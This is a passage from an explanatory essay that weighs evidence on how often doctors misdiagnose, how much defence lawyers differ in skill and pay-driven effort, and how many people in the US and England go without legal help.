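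Researchers usually report agreement as kappa, which allows for the fact that two people would sometimes agree by luck:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.63, higher than in most comparable studies, but their reviewers chose between three answers: no new diagnosis, an accurate new diagnosis, or a missed opportunity. Much of their agreement was about whether there had been a new diagnosis. On whether there was an error, the two reviewers agreed in 91.7% of consultations, but they would have agreed in 89.0% by chance because both flagged so few errors. Kappa for that simpler question is only about 0.25.

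The error rate a study reports can depend heavily on how it settles disagreements between reviewers. In the English study, the rate would be 1.7% if both reviewers had to identify an error independently, and 10% if one reviewer's suspicion were enough. After discussing the cases, the reviewers agreed on 89 errors in 2,057 consultations, or 4.3%.

A standard form helps reviewers find diagnostic errors, but it still misclassifies some records. *Accuracy of the Safer Dx Instrument to Identify Diagnostic Errors* tested a popular form on 389 records that earlier reviewers had already judged. The form identified 71% of the known errors and correctly cleared 90% of the other records. If reviewers used it on 1,000 visits that included 50 errors, they would find about 36 of the errors and wrongly flag 95 of the 950 sound visits. The measured error rate would be 13% when the true rate was 5%. Gaps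 in the records lower the count, which is one reason Singh and colleagues think their own figure is too low.

### Clinics, emergency departments and wards

Two recent studies examined diagnostic errors in hospital inpatients. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed a random sample of ordinary medical patients at five Swiss hospitals. *Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Adults Who Died or Were Transferred* (Auerbach, Lee and colleagues, 2024) included only patients who had died or gone to intensive care, at 29 American academic hospitals.

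| Setting | Source | Sample | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US primary care, 2006–07 | Singh and colleagues | 1,957 reviewed visits, scaled up to 81,483 patients | Missed opportunity | 6.3% of patients in a year |
| English general practice, 2013–14 | Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues | 2,057 consultations | Possible, likely or certain missed opportunity | 4.3% of consultations |
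| Spanish emergency department, patients sent home, 2004 | Newman-Toker and colleagues | 500 patients | First and final diagnoses differ | 4.1% of visits |
| Swiss emergency department, patients admitted | Hautz and colleagues | 755 patients | Meaningful difference from discharge diagnosis | 12% of patients |
| Swiss medical wards, 2022 | Marx and colleagues | 347 patients | Missed opportunity | 15% of patients |
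| US wards, patients who died or went to intensive care, 2019 | Auerbach and colleagues | 2,428 patients | Missed or delayed diagnosis | 23% of patients |

Hospital doctors have more chances to miss a diagnosis than family doctors do, so the last column doesn't show that they are worse doctors. About half of the English consultations involved no new diagnosis, which left the family doctor little chance to get one wrong. Among the rest, the error rate was roughly 8% to 9%. A ward patient may stay for a week, giving doctors many chances to miss something.

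The emergency figures depend on very few patients. In the Spanish study, reviewers found errors in 20% of the 250 patients who came back within 72 hours and in about ten (4%) of 250 who didn't. Because more than 99% of patients didn't come back, those ten largely determine the result. Newman-Toker and colleagues combined this study with the Swiss one to get an overall rate of 5.7% per emergency visit. They found it reassuring that this was close to the 6.3% for American primary care, but the 6.3% is per patient over a year. The primary care rate per visit is less than half the emergency rate.

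The 23% is high partly because the sample was made up of patients who died or suddenly needed intensive care, who are more likely than others to have had a wrong diagnosis. Similarly, visits to American clinics that ended in an unplanned hospital stay had ten times the error rate of ordinary visits. Jeffrey Schnipper, one of the researchers, said in a statement from Brigham and Women's Hospital that the study does not show how often errors happen in hospital overall. Reviewers thought an error had contributed to 6.6% of the deaths.

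The Swiss ward study is the better guide to ordinary hospital patients, though it is small and its reviewers also struggled to agree (kappa was 0.43). They thought diagnostic errors had harmed 43 of the 52 patients who had one. The harm was moderate for 30 patients, such as a longer stay or an extra procedure, and major for five. In 40 of the 52 cases, the doctors had considered the right diagnosis too late or not at all.

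### The estimate of 795,000 serious harms

Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable 795,000 Americans a year. Nobody counted these people. The estimate comes from multiplying three numbers for each disease:

Serious harms = people with the disease × share missed × share of misses that cause serious harm

About 952,000 Americans have a stroke each year, and doctors at first miss 17.5% of these, or about 166,000. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate that about 56% of the missed strokes, or 94,000, end in death or permanent disability. They started with five studies of errors of all kinds, in which 374 of 1,216 errors (30.8%) caused such harm, and then adjusted this share for each disease using the severity of harm in malpractice claims.

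The same calculation for 15 diseases, all of them infections, cancers or problems with blood vessels, produced 403,000 serious harms. Adding other diseases in those three groups, using average error rates, brought the total to 603,000. Earlier research had attributed 75.8% of serious harms to the three groups, so the researchers divided by 0.758 to get 795,000 serious harms, including 371,000 deaths. Nearly half of the total therefore comes from diseases for which they had no specific error rate.

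*How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?* (Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber, 2023), an editorial in the journal that published the study, discusses the study's weaknesses. Its main concern is the 30.8% figure, which is used in every calculation. Two of the five studies behind that figure asked doctors to recall an error, and people tend to remember the ones that ended badly. Two others searched for records in which something had gone wrong. These four studies are therefore likely to overstate harm. The fifth used voluntary incident reports, which probably miss serious cases.

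They also objected to counting secondary diagnoses, conditions that were not the main reason for a hospital stay. A missed disease that killed or disabled someone would probably appear as the main diagnosis. Counting only main diagnoses reduces the total to 549,000, a figure the original study also reports. According to the editorial, this is closer to the truth. In addition, some of the patients counted would have died even with a prompt diagnosis, and without a comparison group nobody knows how many.

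Newman-Toker and colleagues anticipated some of this in the original study. They argue that secondary diagnoses belong in the count because a patient in hospital with a heart infection can also have a stroke that doctors miss. They acknowledge uncertainty about how many of the harms are preventable. They also compare their total with one of 855,000 (range 490,000 to 1,659,000) drawn from separate studies of clinics, emergency departments and wards. That comparison is weaker support than it seems, because the emergency department part relies on the 2022 review, whose figures are disputed.

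In that review, Newman-Toker, Peterson and Badihian estimated that misdiagnosis in American emergency departments causes 250,000 deaths a year. ACEP Now's *An Incorrect Report on Emergency Department Diagnostic Errors* (2023) objects that the review's national estimates come from three small studies with 1,758 patients in total. The death rate comes from just one of them, a Canadian study of 503 emergency patients in which one died after a late diagnosis of a torn aorta. Applying that rate of 0.2% to 130 million visits gives roughly 250,000 deaths. Because the rate is based on a single death, its statistical uncertainty runs from 0.005% to 1.1%, or from about 6,500 deaths to 1.4 million. One of the experts who advised on the review had called the national extrapolation a "fatal flaw", according to ACEP Now's *Report on ED Diagnostic Errors Sparks Controversy*.

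The reviewers replied that they hadn't relied on one death. Freeman's *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates* quotes their argument that a second study gave a similar rate and that autopsy research supported it. The second study appears to be the Swiss one, in which 8 of the 93 patients with a meaningful change of diagnosis died, compared with 25 of the other 662. Eight deaths at one hospital are not much stronger evidence than one. In a separate letter to emergency doctors, Newman-Toker and Robinson (2022) accepted that the evidence was imperfect and called a 5.7% error rate a testament to the doctors' skill.

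Half a million serious harms from misdiagnosis a year is easier to defend than 795,000, but either figure could be far off. With either one, the risk to any one patient could still be small. By the higher estimate, doctors at first miss about 11% of cases of dangerous disease, but misdiagnosis causes serious harm in fewer than 0.1% of visits.

### A second opinion on the same case

Dizziness gives the clearest example of how much a diagnosis can depend on which doctor the patient sees. In a trial that Newman-Toker, Peterson and Badihian describe, 68 emergency patients had disorders of the inner ear. The emergency team diagnosed 9 of them correctly, even with brain scans and advice from consultants. A specialist who had only a brief history and recordings of the patients' eye movements diagnosed 50 correctly. A second emergency doctor would probably not have helped these patients much. The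 result needs independent confirmation, partly because Newman-Toker is an inventor on a provisional patent for diagnosing stroke in dizzy patients with a smartphone.

A later diagnosis isn't always more accurate. The same review mentions a study of patients with vague symptoms in which ward doctors replaced a correct diagnosis from the emergency department with a wrong one more often than might be expected. This casts some doubt on any study that treats the discharge diagnosis as the truth.

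Reviewers who look for errors are also giving second opinions, with the advantage of hindsight. The two English doctors could see at least nine months of each patient's later records and still disagreed about most of the cases that either had flagged. Discussion reduced their 207 suspected errors to 89. At the Swiss hospitals, reviewers first agreed on just 18 errors, and discussion added 32 of the 48 cases on which they had differed. So when a second doctor disagrees with the first, the patient has a good reason to investigate further but doesn't yet know who is right.

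### Hard cases or weak doctors

Even a perfectly measured average error rate would not show how much doctors differ. If ten doctors each see the same 100 patients and are wrong 10% of the time on average, all ten might be wrong about the same ten patients, whose diseases are hard to recognise. Or eight of the doctors might never be wrong, while the other two are each wrong about a random half of the patients.

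| | Same hard cases | Two weak doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Spread between doctors (standard deviation) | 0 points | 20 points |
| Chance that a second doctor is wrong when the first was | 100% | 6% |
| Error rate if the patient follows the majority of three doctors | 10% | 1.7% |

In the first town, another opinion from the same kind of doctor is useless and may even do harm, because two doctors who agree on the wrong answer sound more convincing than one. The patient needs a different test or a specialist. In the second town, almost any other doctor would correct the mistake. But a patient there who always followed the second doctor instead of the first would still get a wrong diagnosis 10% of the time, because the second doctor is just as likely to be a weak one. The second opinion helps because the patient can see that the two doctors disagree and ask a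 third.

Doctors see both easy and hard cases, and their error rates vary widely by disease. They miss about 1.5% of heart attacks but 62% of spinal abscesses, according to Newman-Toker and colleagues. The United States has about 1.2 million heart attacks a year and only 14,000 spinal abscesses, so many doctors will rarely see an abscess. On the Swiss wards, Marx and colleagues found errors in 21% of patients with three or more active conditions and 9% of the others.

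The ninefold gap in miss rates between the VHA's radiologists suggests that weak doctors matter too. Most studies of error rates don't follow individual doctors, so they can't detect weak ones. Newman-Toker and colleagues point out that a single doctor could in principle have made every error in the Spanish emergency study. In England, errors clustered within practices less than the researchers had expected, which is some evidence that the errors didn't come mainly from a few very bad practices. But a weak doctor could still go unnoticed in a practice where the other doctors are good.

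A patient usually can't tell which kind of error is more likely, but the symptoms are a clue. If they are typical of a common disease but the diagnosis doesn't seem to fit, another doctor of the same kind may be enough. If they are vague, or the patient has several illnesses at once, a specialist or a new test is more likely to help. Diseases also tend to become easier to recognise as they advance, so going back when symptoms persist can help, even to the same doctor, though waiting is dangerous when a stroke is possible.

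## How much lawyers differ in skill

Criminal defence offers the clearest evidence of how much lawyers differ, because many American courts assign lawyers to poor defendants in rotation. In Travis County, Texas, which includes Austin, private lawyers join a list called the wheel to get this work. Each new misdemeanour case goes to the next eligible lawyer in alphabetical order, and that lawyer can't refuse it. Mikdash and colleagues used the wheel to compare 180 lawyers who handled 20,895 charges filed between 2013 and 2022.

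The study left out cases in which something other than the rota might have decided which lawyer got the case. Until 2015 judges could override the rota, so the study dropped the 11% of cases in which a judge had picked the lawyer. Defendants could ask for a Spanish speaker, so it dropped everyone whose surname was most likely Hispanic, about 40%. It dropped assault charges because they often come with a felony charge, which some lawyers on the misdemeanour list aren't allowed to handle. It also excluded felonies and lawyers with fewer than 29 charges. In the remaining cases, the type of charge and the defendant's age, sex and record did not predict the quality of the lawyer, which suggests that the rota worked. But the results don't cover Hispanic defendants or serious crimes.

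A lawyer one standard deviation better than average raised the chance of a dismissal by 2.4 percentage points (a relative increase of 5%), or about one extra dismissal in every 42 charges. Moving from a lawyer at the 10th percentile of quality to one at the 90th raised it by 6 points (11%). A third of charges led to a jail sentence, and a lawyer one standard deviation better than average lowered that share by 0.8 points.

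The true differences are probably larger, because the adjustment for luck pulls the lawyers' estimates closer together. If every lawyer had the average caseload of 116 charges, a spread of 2.4 points after this adjustment would mean a true spread of nearly 4 points and a gap of about 10 points between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

An older estimate from Las Vegas needs correcting in the other direction. *The Luck of the Draw* (Abrams and Yoon, 2007) studied 76 public defenders, whom the government employs to represent poor defendants. The office books its lawyers for hearing dates months ahead, before anyone knows which defendants will appear. In 11,866 felony cases, an average of 39% of clients went to jail or prison. The rate was 14 percentage points higher for clients of a defender at the 10th percentile than for clients of one at the 90th.

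The 14 points seem to include luck as well as skill. With about 156 cases each, equally good lawyers would show a gap of around 10 points by chance. Variances add, so the part due to skill is roughly √(14² − 10²), or about 10 points. The corrections are rough, but they bring the estimates for the two places close together. The sentence lengths in the Las Vegas study are less useful, because Abrams and Yoon put the gap between good and bad defenders at 1.2 months in their introduction and 5.8 months in their results.

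### Why Black defendants gained more

A good lawyer made more difference to Black defendants in Travis County than to White ones. Having a lawyer who was one standard deviation better raised the chance of a dismissal by 4 percentage points (7.1%) for Black defendants and 2 points (3.9%) for White ones. Mikdash and colleagues also found that having a lawyer from the top tenth, rather than one of the rest, raised dismissals by 12% to 17% more for Black defendants than for White ones, and lowered jail sentences by 13% to 22% more.

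The top lawyers got more of their Black clients' cases dismissed before trial, and these clients' cases ended 25 to 36 days sooner. The lawyers did not file noticeably more motions for them or take more of their cases to trial, although these estimates are imprecise. The extra benefit came mainly from charges that are hard to prove, such as disorderly conduct, where the outcome depends on someone's judgement of what the defendant did or intended. For charges with clearer evidence, such as drug possession, the extra benefit was too small to distinguish from zero.

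The most likely explanation is that good lawyers persuade prosecutors to drop doubtful cases against Black defendants that would otherwise go ahead, but this is an inference because nobody recorded those conversations. It is also unclear whether defending Black and White clients takes different skills. Lawyers who did well for Black clients were hardly better than average for White ones, but each lawyer had only about 38 charges against Black defendants. With so few charges, luck would make a lawyer's results for the two groups differ even if the lawyer were equally skilled at defending both.

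### Public defenders and appointed private lawyers

The gaps are larger between ways of organising defence. From April 1993, a court clerk in Philadelphia sent every fifth poor murder defendant to the public defender's office and the rest to private lawyers appointed by judges. In *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (2012), Anderson and Heaton compared 3,157 of these defendants and estimated that a public defender cut the murder conviction rate by 19%, the chance of a life sentence by 62% and the expected time in prison by 24%.

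Some defendants changed lawyers after the clerk had assigned them. Of those sent to the public defender, 59.2% were actually represented by one, compared with 15.5% of the others. Anderson and Heaton therefore divided the difference in results by the difference in representation. For life sentences, which 19.5% of the first group and 26.2% of the second received:

Effect of a public defender = (19.5 − 26.2) / (0.592 − 0.155) = −15 percentage points

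Adjusting for the defendants' records, charges and other characteristics made it 16 points, which is 62% of 26.2%.

The fall in life sentences is the most reliable of the three results. It was at least as large when Anderson and Heaton compared only people charged in the same case, who face much the same witnesses and police work. In that comparison, the fall in expected prison time shrank from 2.6 years to less than one and could have been due to chance. The fall in murder convictions is also uncertain. It is only 5 points before adjustment, which could easily be due to chance, and 11 points afterwards, a larger change than adjustment should make when assignment is random.

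About 80% of defendants were convicted of at least one charge, whether they had a public defender or another lawyer. But public defenders' clients were 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty, apparently because their lawyers persuaded them to admit a lesser charge rather than risk a life sentence.

Each of these clients also had two salaried lawyers, with help from investigators and from specialists who researched the client's background, and the office could hire experts without asking a judge. Most appointed lawyers had one-person practices and needed a judge's permission to pay an expert. The 62% therefore measures the difference between two systems and is weak evidence of how much individual lawyers vary within either. Anderson had worked in another unit of the public defender's organisation until 2004, which could have biased the study, although random assignment leaves less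 room for bias than most designs do.

Federal courts show a smaller gap in the same direction. *An Analysis of the Performance of Federal Indigent Defense Counsel* (Iyengar, 2007) compares public defenders with private "panel" lawyers, whom the government pays by the hour, in about 45,000 cases from districts where assignment appeared to be random. Panel lawyers' clients received sentences about five months longer, or nearly eight months longer by another calculation. About 97% of defendants were found guilty, so conviction rates could not differ much. Much of the gap in sentences came from plea bargaining, and panel lawyers were 8 percentage points less likely to negotiate a plea to a lesser charge.

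Shem-Tov (2022) compared co-defendants, some with public defenders and others with court-appointed lawyers. Those with public defenders were 6.4% less likely to be convicted and 22% less likely to go to prison, and their expected time in prison was 10% shorter.

Comparisons without random assignment can miss most of an effect like this. When Anderson and Heaton used the more common method of adjusting for recorded differences between clients, they estimated that life sentences fell by 5 percentage points instead of 16. Clients who keep a public defender differ from those who switch lawyers, often in ways that court records don't show.

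### The same lawyer on different pay

Court-appointed lawyers could get worse results because weaker lawyers take the work or because good lawyers put less effort into it. *Is Your Lawyer a Lemon?* (Agan, Freedman and Owens, 2017) separated these explanations using 64,209 felony charges in Bexar County, Texas, which includes San Antonio. Two-thirds of the lawyers there took both court appointments and paying clients in the same year, so the study could compare the same lawyer's results for both kinds of client.

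Appointed lawyers' clients were 18.3 percentage points more likely to be convicted than clients who had hired their own lawyer. The gap breaks down roughly as follows:

| Source of the gap in convictions | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Differences between the cases and clients | 8 |
| Differences between the lawyers | 2 |
| Still there when the same lawyer is compared in both roles | 8 |

The 2 points attributed to differences between lawyers could be due to chance. Lawyers' quality mattered more for some other outcomes, accounting for about two-fifths of the gap in incarceration among convicted defendants. In the published version, Agan, Freedman and Owens (2021) conclude that worse lawyers are not the main reason for the worse results, and that reformers should focus on incentives.

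Lawyers had a financial reason to do less work on appointed cases. A lawyer in San Antonio could charge a private client about $200 an hour, while the court paid a flat fee of around $500 for an appointed case that ended in a guilty plea. A lawyer who spent more than two and a half hours on such a case earned less per hour than a private client would pay. Lawyers finished their appointed cases 13% faster than their privately paid ones. In a 2010 survey, they also reported spending fewer hours on appointed cases, filing fewer motions and holding fewer hearings.

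Agan and colleagues found little support for another possible explanation, that clients work better with a lawyer they have chosen. Defendants did no better when the court happened to assign them the kind of lawyer that similar people hired, judging by race, sex, experience and distance from home.

People who can pay for a lawyer may have other advantages, such as relatives who can find witnesses, or may be paying because they know their case is strong. Agan and colleagues ran several checks and concluded that such hidden differences probably played only a small part, but they couldn't randomly decide who paid.

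A study of a fee change in North Carolina avoids this problem, since all the defendants had publicly funded lawyers. *Flat Fee Compensation, Lawyer Incentives, and Case Outcomes in Indigent Criminal Defense* (Lee, 2021) examines six counties that had to switch from hourly pay to a flat fee per case in 2017, while the others kept hourly pay. A later summary, *Compensation and Incentives in Public Defense*, reports that the switch made defendants 11% more likely to be convicted and 37% more likely to be incarcerated. Some lawyers may have stopped taking these cases when the fees changed, but together with the San Antonio results, this is good evidence that pay affects how well lawyers do their job.

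Lawyers' incentives depend on more than whether they are paid by the hour or a flat fee. Iyengar's panel lawyers were paid by the hour, and for much of the period they earned more for time in court than for other work. They negotiated fewer pleas than the public defenders and took about 20 days longer to finish a case. In Philadelphia, appointed lawyers got a flat fee of $1,333 to $2,000 for preparing a murder case, plus up to $400 for each day of trial. This gave them a financial reason to go to trial but not to prepare for it. Anderson and Heaton calculated that, at these rates, two lawyers working the usual hours for a federal death penalty trial would have earned just over $2 an hour each.

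Low pay can also limit how much work a conscientious lawyer can afford to do. In Virginia, JLARC's *Indigent Criminal Defense and Commonwealth's Attorneys* estimated that defending someone against a misdemeanour drunk-driving charge takes about six and a half hours. The state's cap on fees covers only about 20% of that time. One lawyer told the commission that a single private client facing such a charge paid $1,500, as much as a dozen misdemeanour charges paid in court-appointed work.

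A lawyer's record reflects effort and working conditions as well as ability. A lawyer who does badly in court-appointed cases may be able to do better for paying clients.

### Experience and law school

Clients often judge lawyers by their experience and education, but studies disagree about whether either is a good sign.

| | Las Vegas public defenders | Travis County appointed lawyers | Lawyers in three federal districts |
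|---|---|---|---|
| More experience | Shorter sentences, slightly less incarceration | Slightly lower quality | Fewer convictions, shorter sentences |
| Higher-ranked law school | No clear difference | Slightly lower quality for top-20 graduates | Fewer convictions, shorter sentences |

In Las Vegas, clients whose defenders had ten more years in the office received sentences 1.2 months (17%) shorter and were 1.7 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated. Experienced defenders were also less likely to let a client plead guilty to the original charge. In Travis County, by contrast, the lawyers with the highest value-added had somewhat less experience than the others.

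The findings may conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Abrams and Yoon counted years in a single public defender's office, where a lawyer deals with the same judges and prosecutors every week. Mikdash and colleagues used bar records to count years since each lawyer left law school, so a lawyer with 25 years by that measure may have spent many of them on divorces or contracts. The studies also measured different case outcomes, and a skill that shortens a felony sentence may not help much in getting a misdemeanour dismissed.

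Another reason is that lawyers good enough to attract paying clients may stop taking appointments. In San Antonio, new lawyers got the vast majority of their cases from the court, and the share fell as they gained experience. Suppose ten lawyers join a rota, five with dismissal rates 4 points above average and five with rates 4 points below. Over 20 years each improves by 2 points, but four of the five strong ones leave for private practice. The six who remain have all improved, but their average is 0.7 points lower than that of a new group like the original ten.

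Defenders leaving their jobs could also distort the Las Vegas result. Abrams and Yoon point out that their estimate understates the benefit of experience if the better defenders leave sooner, and overstates it if the weaker ones do. Neither study followed the same lawyers for many years, which would settle the question.

The conflict is also smaller than it first appears. Mikdash and colleagues tested directly whether experience affected the chance of a dismissal and found no effect. So the evidence shows a modest benefit from experience in one place and little or none in the other. It is reasonable to think that lawyers improve with practice, but a client who chooses the older of two lawyers on a court's list shouldn't expect much benefit.

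The federal results look more favourable to experience, but the size of the effect is hard to believe. Iyengar reports that each extra year of experience cut sentences by about five months. The average sentence in her data was around 30 months, so six extra years would have reduced it to zero. It is easier to accept her more general finding that experience, law school, pay and caseload together accounted for over half of the gap in sentences between public defenders and panel lawyers.

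Selection can also hide the value of a good law school. An office with a high hiring standard will take graduates of lesser schools only if they are impressive in other ways, so the school may make no difference among the lawyers it hires, even if it does among lawyers in general. Abrams and Yoon suggest that selection could also explain why Hispanic defenders in Las Vegas obtained shorter sentences than their colleagues, since the office may have attracted unusually strong Hispanic applicants.

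In Travis County, race, years of experience and attendance at a top-20 law school together explained only 8% of the variation in lawyers' measured quality. These traits may explain more of the variation in true quality, because measured quality partly reflects luck, which no trait can predict. But most of the difference in quality between lawyers doesn't appear in an online profile.

### Civil cases and everyday advice

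The tenant whose landlord is suing him needs a civil lawyer, and civil lawyers are much harder to compare. Abrams and Yoon give several reasons. Clients and lawyers choose each other, so a lawyer's good results may come from attracting good cases. Several lawyers may share the work, and outsiders can't tell who contributed what. Most cases end before trial, often in a private settlement. Advice that never leads to a court case, such as how to word a will or whether to sign a lease, leaves even less evidence.

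One alternative is to ask judges, who see many lawyers at work. Posner and Yoon (2010), in *What Judges Think of the Quality of Legal Representation*, surveyed federal and state judges, 666 of them according to Litigation and Trial's *Judges on the Quality of Legal Representation* (2010). The judges saw significant disparities in the quality of representation within and between areas of law, which could often be traced to how much money the two sides had. They also suggested that a mismatch between lawyers may sway juries more in civil cases than in criminal ones.

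According to passages on criminal cases reproduced in Federal Tax Crimes' *Posner and Yoon on What Judges Think* (2011), judges saw significant disparities in 20% to 40% of the cases they heard. Federal judges generally thought public defenders were about as good as prosecutors, and that prosecutors were significantly better than court-appointed lawyers. That ranking agrees with Iyengar's results from randomly assigned cases, which is a reason to take the judges' views of civil lawyers seriously too.

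Judges still can't tell us much about ordinary legal advice, because they don't see the client who was wrongly told not to sue or the dispute that a good letter settled in a week. A gap in skill between opposing lawyers is also different from the spread across the profession. If two excellent lawyers face each other in one courtroom and two poor ones in the next, neither judge would notice a mismatch.

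Of the findings on criminal defence, the importance of incentives is the most likely to apply to other legal work. A private lawyer who charges a fixed price for a will or an eviction case also earns more per hour by finishing quickly, while one who bills by the hour has a reason to take longer. Paying clients may restrain both by complaining or switching lawyers, but probably only weakly, because they can't easily tell how much work their case needed.

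The size of the differences is much less certain to carry over to everyday practice. They could be larger there, because the criminal studies covered fairly similar lawyers. Travis County required at least a year of criminal practice to join its misdemeanour list, and the Las Vegas office trained its recruits and started them on misdemeanours. Someone who picks a lawyer from an advertisement may get one who rarely handles their kind of problem. But in a simple matter, almost any competent lawyer may give the same answer. Mistakes outside court may also last longer, such as an error in a will that nobody finds until the client has died, because there is no opponent or judge to point them out.

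Some civil results depend on things a lawyer can't control. *Legal Assistance for Evictions* (Caspi and Rafkin, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Memphis in which the effect of giving tenants a lawyer shrank by about three-quarters after an emergency rent programme ended. If a tenant really owes eight months' rent and no rent programme can help, the difference between a good lawyer and an average one may be small.

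A tenant can ask how often a lawyer defends tenants in the court hearing his case, how the lawyer is paid and how many hours the fee covers, though he can't look up how much any lawyer improves clients' results. A legal aid volunteer who knows housing law and has an afternoon to read his lease could serve him better than a more experienced lawyer who has taken the case for a small flat fee.

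## Who gets a professional, and who gets no advice

The tenant can compare a legal aid volunteer with a flat-fee lawyer only if he can reach both, and most people with a legal problem reach neither. An American accused of a crime who can't afford a lawyer gets one free. People in civil cases generally have no right to a free lawyer, even when they could lose their home.

*The Justice Gap* (2022), from the Legal Services Corporation, gives the latest national figures for the United States. The corporation, which Congress created to fund civil legal aid, commissioned a late-2021 survey of 2,003 adults with household incomes up to 125% of the federal poverty level and 3,305 with higher incomes. The low-income group got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of the problems that had substantially affected them in the past year.

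It would be easy to conclude that lawyers turned these people away, but most never asked. According to the Legal Services Corporation's *Seeking and Receiving Legal Help*, low-income adults sought legal help for only 25% of their substantial problems. They got less help than they needed for 66% of the problems they did ask about. The 92% is therefore made up as follows:

Justice gap = 75% (didn't ask) + 25% × 66% (asked but got too little) ≈ 92%

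Richer people don't ask much more often. The difference is that they usually get enough help when they do.

| | Income up to 125% of poverty level | Income of at least 400% of poverty level |
|---|---|---|
| Sought legal help for a substantial problem | 25% | 32% |
| Got enough help, when they asked | 34% | about 69% |
| Got no help or not enough | 92% | 78% |

The 69% follows from the other two figures in its column. The survey counts every problem for which people never sought help as part of the gap, though some of them may have managed well alone. The 92% is therefore an upper limit on how often a low-income American needed a lawyer and went without.

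### Half of problems or a tenth

In England and Wales, the share of people who get professional help depends mostly on who counts as a professional. The Legal Services Board and Law Society's *Online survey of individuals’ handling of legal issues in England and Wales* collected about 18,000 responses in late 2023. Of those with a legal issue, 52% had help from experts, who included doctors and insurance companies, 11% had help only from people such as friends or relatives, and 38% had none. Legal Futures' *People becoming less likely to seek professional help with legal issues* reports that in disputes, the main adviser was a solicitor for only 19%.

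The government's survey gives a much lower figure. For the *Legal Problem and Resolution Survey 2023*, Ames, Gallop and colleagues (2024) interviewed 10,324 adults about problems in the previous 18 months. Only 9% of those with a problem got help from a solicitor, barrister, law centre or the state's legal advice service, and 5% used a solicitor's firm. Another 28% had no legal adviser but got help from a body such as a local council, a housing association or the charity Citizens Advice. This survey also left out most routine work for which people nearly always hire a professional, such as buying a house. The 9% figure is more useful for a comparison with lawyers.

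The Legal Services Board estimated that 32% of adults whose dispute had ended had an unmet legal need, and its *Two in three people have legal problems* puts the figure for 2019 at 31%. Both figures are far lower than the American 92%, mainly because the British method first establishes whether the person needed support, and about half did.

Cost is the most obvious reason for going without professional help. It deterred 46% of low-income Americans who went without legal help for at least one problem. In England and Wales, 30% gave it as a reason for not using a solicitor or barrister, as did 49% in the poorest households. In the Legal Services Board's survey, though, 13% went without help because they assumed it would be too expensive, while 23% thought they already knew enough. People may rule out a solicitor because of the price and still expect to find cheaper help elsewhere.

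Many people also don't realise that their problem is legal. Ames and colleagues found that only 11% saw their problem that way at the start. Someone whose benefits have stopped may see only bad luck or bureaucracy. Low-income Americans thought a lawyer couldn't help with 44% of their problems and weren't sure about another 30%. Distrust adds to this, since only 28% of low-income Americans believed that the civil legal system treats people like them fairly.

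Those who do ask for free help often don't get it. American legal aid organisations turn away 49% of eligible requests and fully resolve 56% of the problems they take on, so about 29 in every 100 eligible requests end with the problem fully resolved. The Legal Services Corporation's *LSC says $2 billion needed* gives the 2026 income limit as $19,950 for a single person. A single tenant who earns $30,000 is over the limit but may still be unable to pay a lawyer. According to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *How the Struggle to Afford Lawyers Affects Middle-Income Americans* (2026), the 52% of American adults who are middle class would almost certainly not qualify for a free lawyer. England may have a milder version of the same problem, since 27% of people with too much money for legal aid had no advice at all, compared with 19% of those who qualified financially.

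### Waiting for a doctor

Most people in rich countries eventually see a doctor. The usual difficulty is delay, and in the United States also cost. A 2025 survey by the staffing company AMN Healthcare found an average wait of 31 days for a new appointment at practices in 15 large American cities, up from 26 days in 2022. In a 2025 poll by KFF, a health research organisation, 36% of American adults said they had skipped or postponed care they needed in the past year because of the cost.

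Patients in England pay nothing to see a family doctor or a hospital specialist, but they have to wait. In September 2025 the National Health Service (NHS) had about 7.4 million cases waiting for planned hospital treatment, and roughly 62% of them had waited less than 18 weeks. The official standard is 92%, which the NHS last met in early 2016.

The Association of American Medical Colleges projected in 2024 that the United States would be short of up to 86,000 doctors by 2036. The NHS in England reported 112,000 vacancies across all roles in its 2023 workforce plan and expected a shortfall of at least 260,000 staff by 2036–37 if nothing changed.

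Medicine has no good equivalent of the legal surveys, in which people report their problems and then what they did about them. A waiting list counts only patients whom a doctor has already referred, so it leaves out people who gave up after 20 minutes on hold, or who decided that the tightness in their chest was only a strained muscle.

### How people find a professional

Price is the first limit on people's choice of lawyer. Legal Futures reports that clients who shopped around were more likely to think they had received value for money, though this doesn't show that they found better lawyers. In the same survey, 88% of people with an adviser were satisfied. Ames and colleagues asked a more demanding question, whether the adviser had helped to resolve or reduce the problem. 51% said yes, 34% said the adviser had made no difference, and 3% said the adviser had made things worse.

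Distance matters most in rural areas. Law360's *Legal Deserts* cites an estimate that at least a third of American counties have no more than one lawyer per 1,000 residents. Roughly 24 million people live in those counties, about 7% of the population, so a shortage of local lawyers can't explain most of the American gap in access to legal advice. Those it does affect may have very little choice. If a town has two lawyers and one works for the landlord, the tenant can only turn locally to the other, even if she mostly writes wills.

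Other people often choose the professional. English patients normally need a family doctor to refer them to a specialist, and American insurers steer patients towards doctors in their network. A referral depends on what the family doctor knows about the specialist. Family doctors see many patients after they have been to a specialist, so they have more to go on than any one patient, but they see far too few to measure the specialist's death rate. Reputation is also a weak guide to survival. The Norwegian patients who switched doctors chose popular ones, but on the available measure these doctors were no better at keeping patients alive.

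There is little direct evidence that poorer clients end up with weaker professionals. In San Antonio, the conviction rates of defendants with court-appointed and privately hired lawyers differed by 18 percentage points, but differences between the lawyers explained only about 2 of those points. In England and Wales, people's income made little difference to where they got advice. American doctors are less willing to take new patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, than new patients with private insurance. That limits poorer patients' choice, but it doesn't show that the doctors who accept them are worse.

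The best studies of quality can't show whether richer people get better professionals, because they rely on rotas and random assignment, which stop money from influencing who gets which professional. Answering the question would require linking clients' incomes to the measured quality of their professionals in places where people choose for themselves. That can't yet be done for civil lawyers, because nobody has a good measure of their quality.

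### A trial of free representation

Simply comparing people who had a lawyer with people who didn't is a poor way to measure how much going without one matters. Lawyers may pick the cases they expect to win, and determined clients may look harder for a lawyer.

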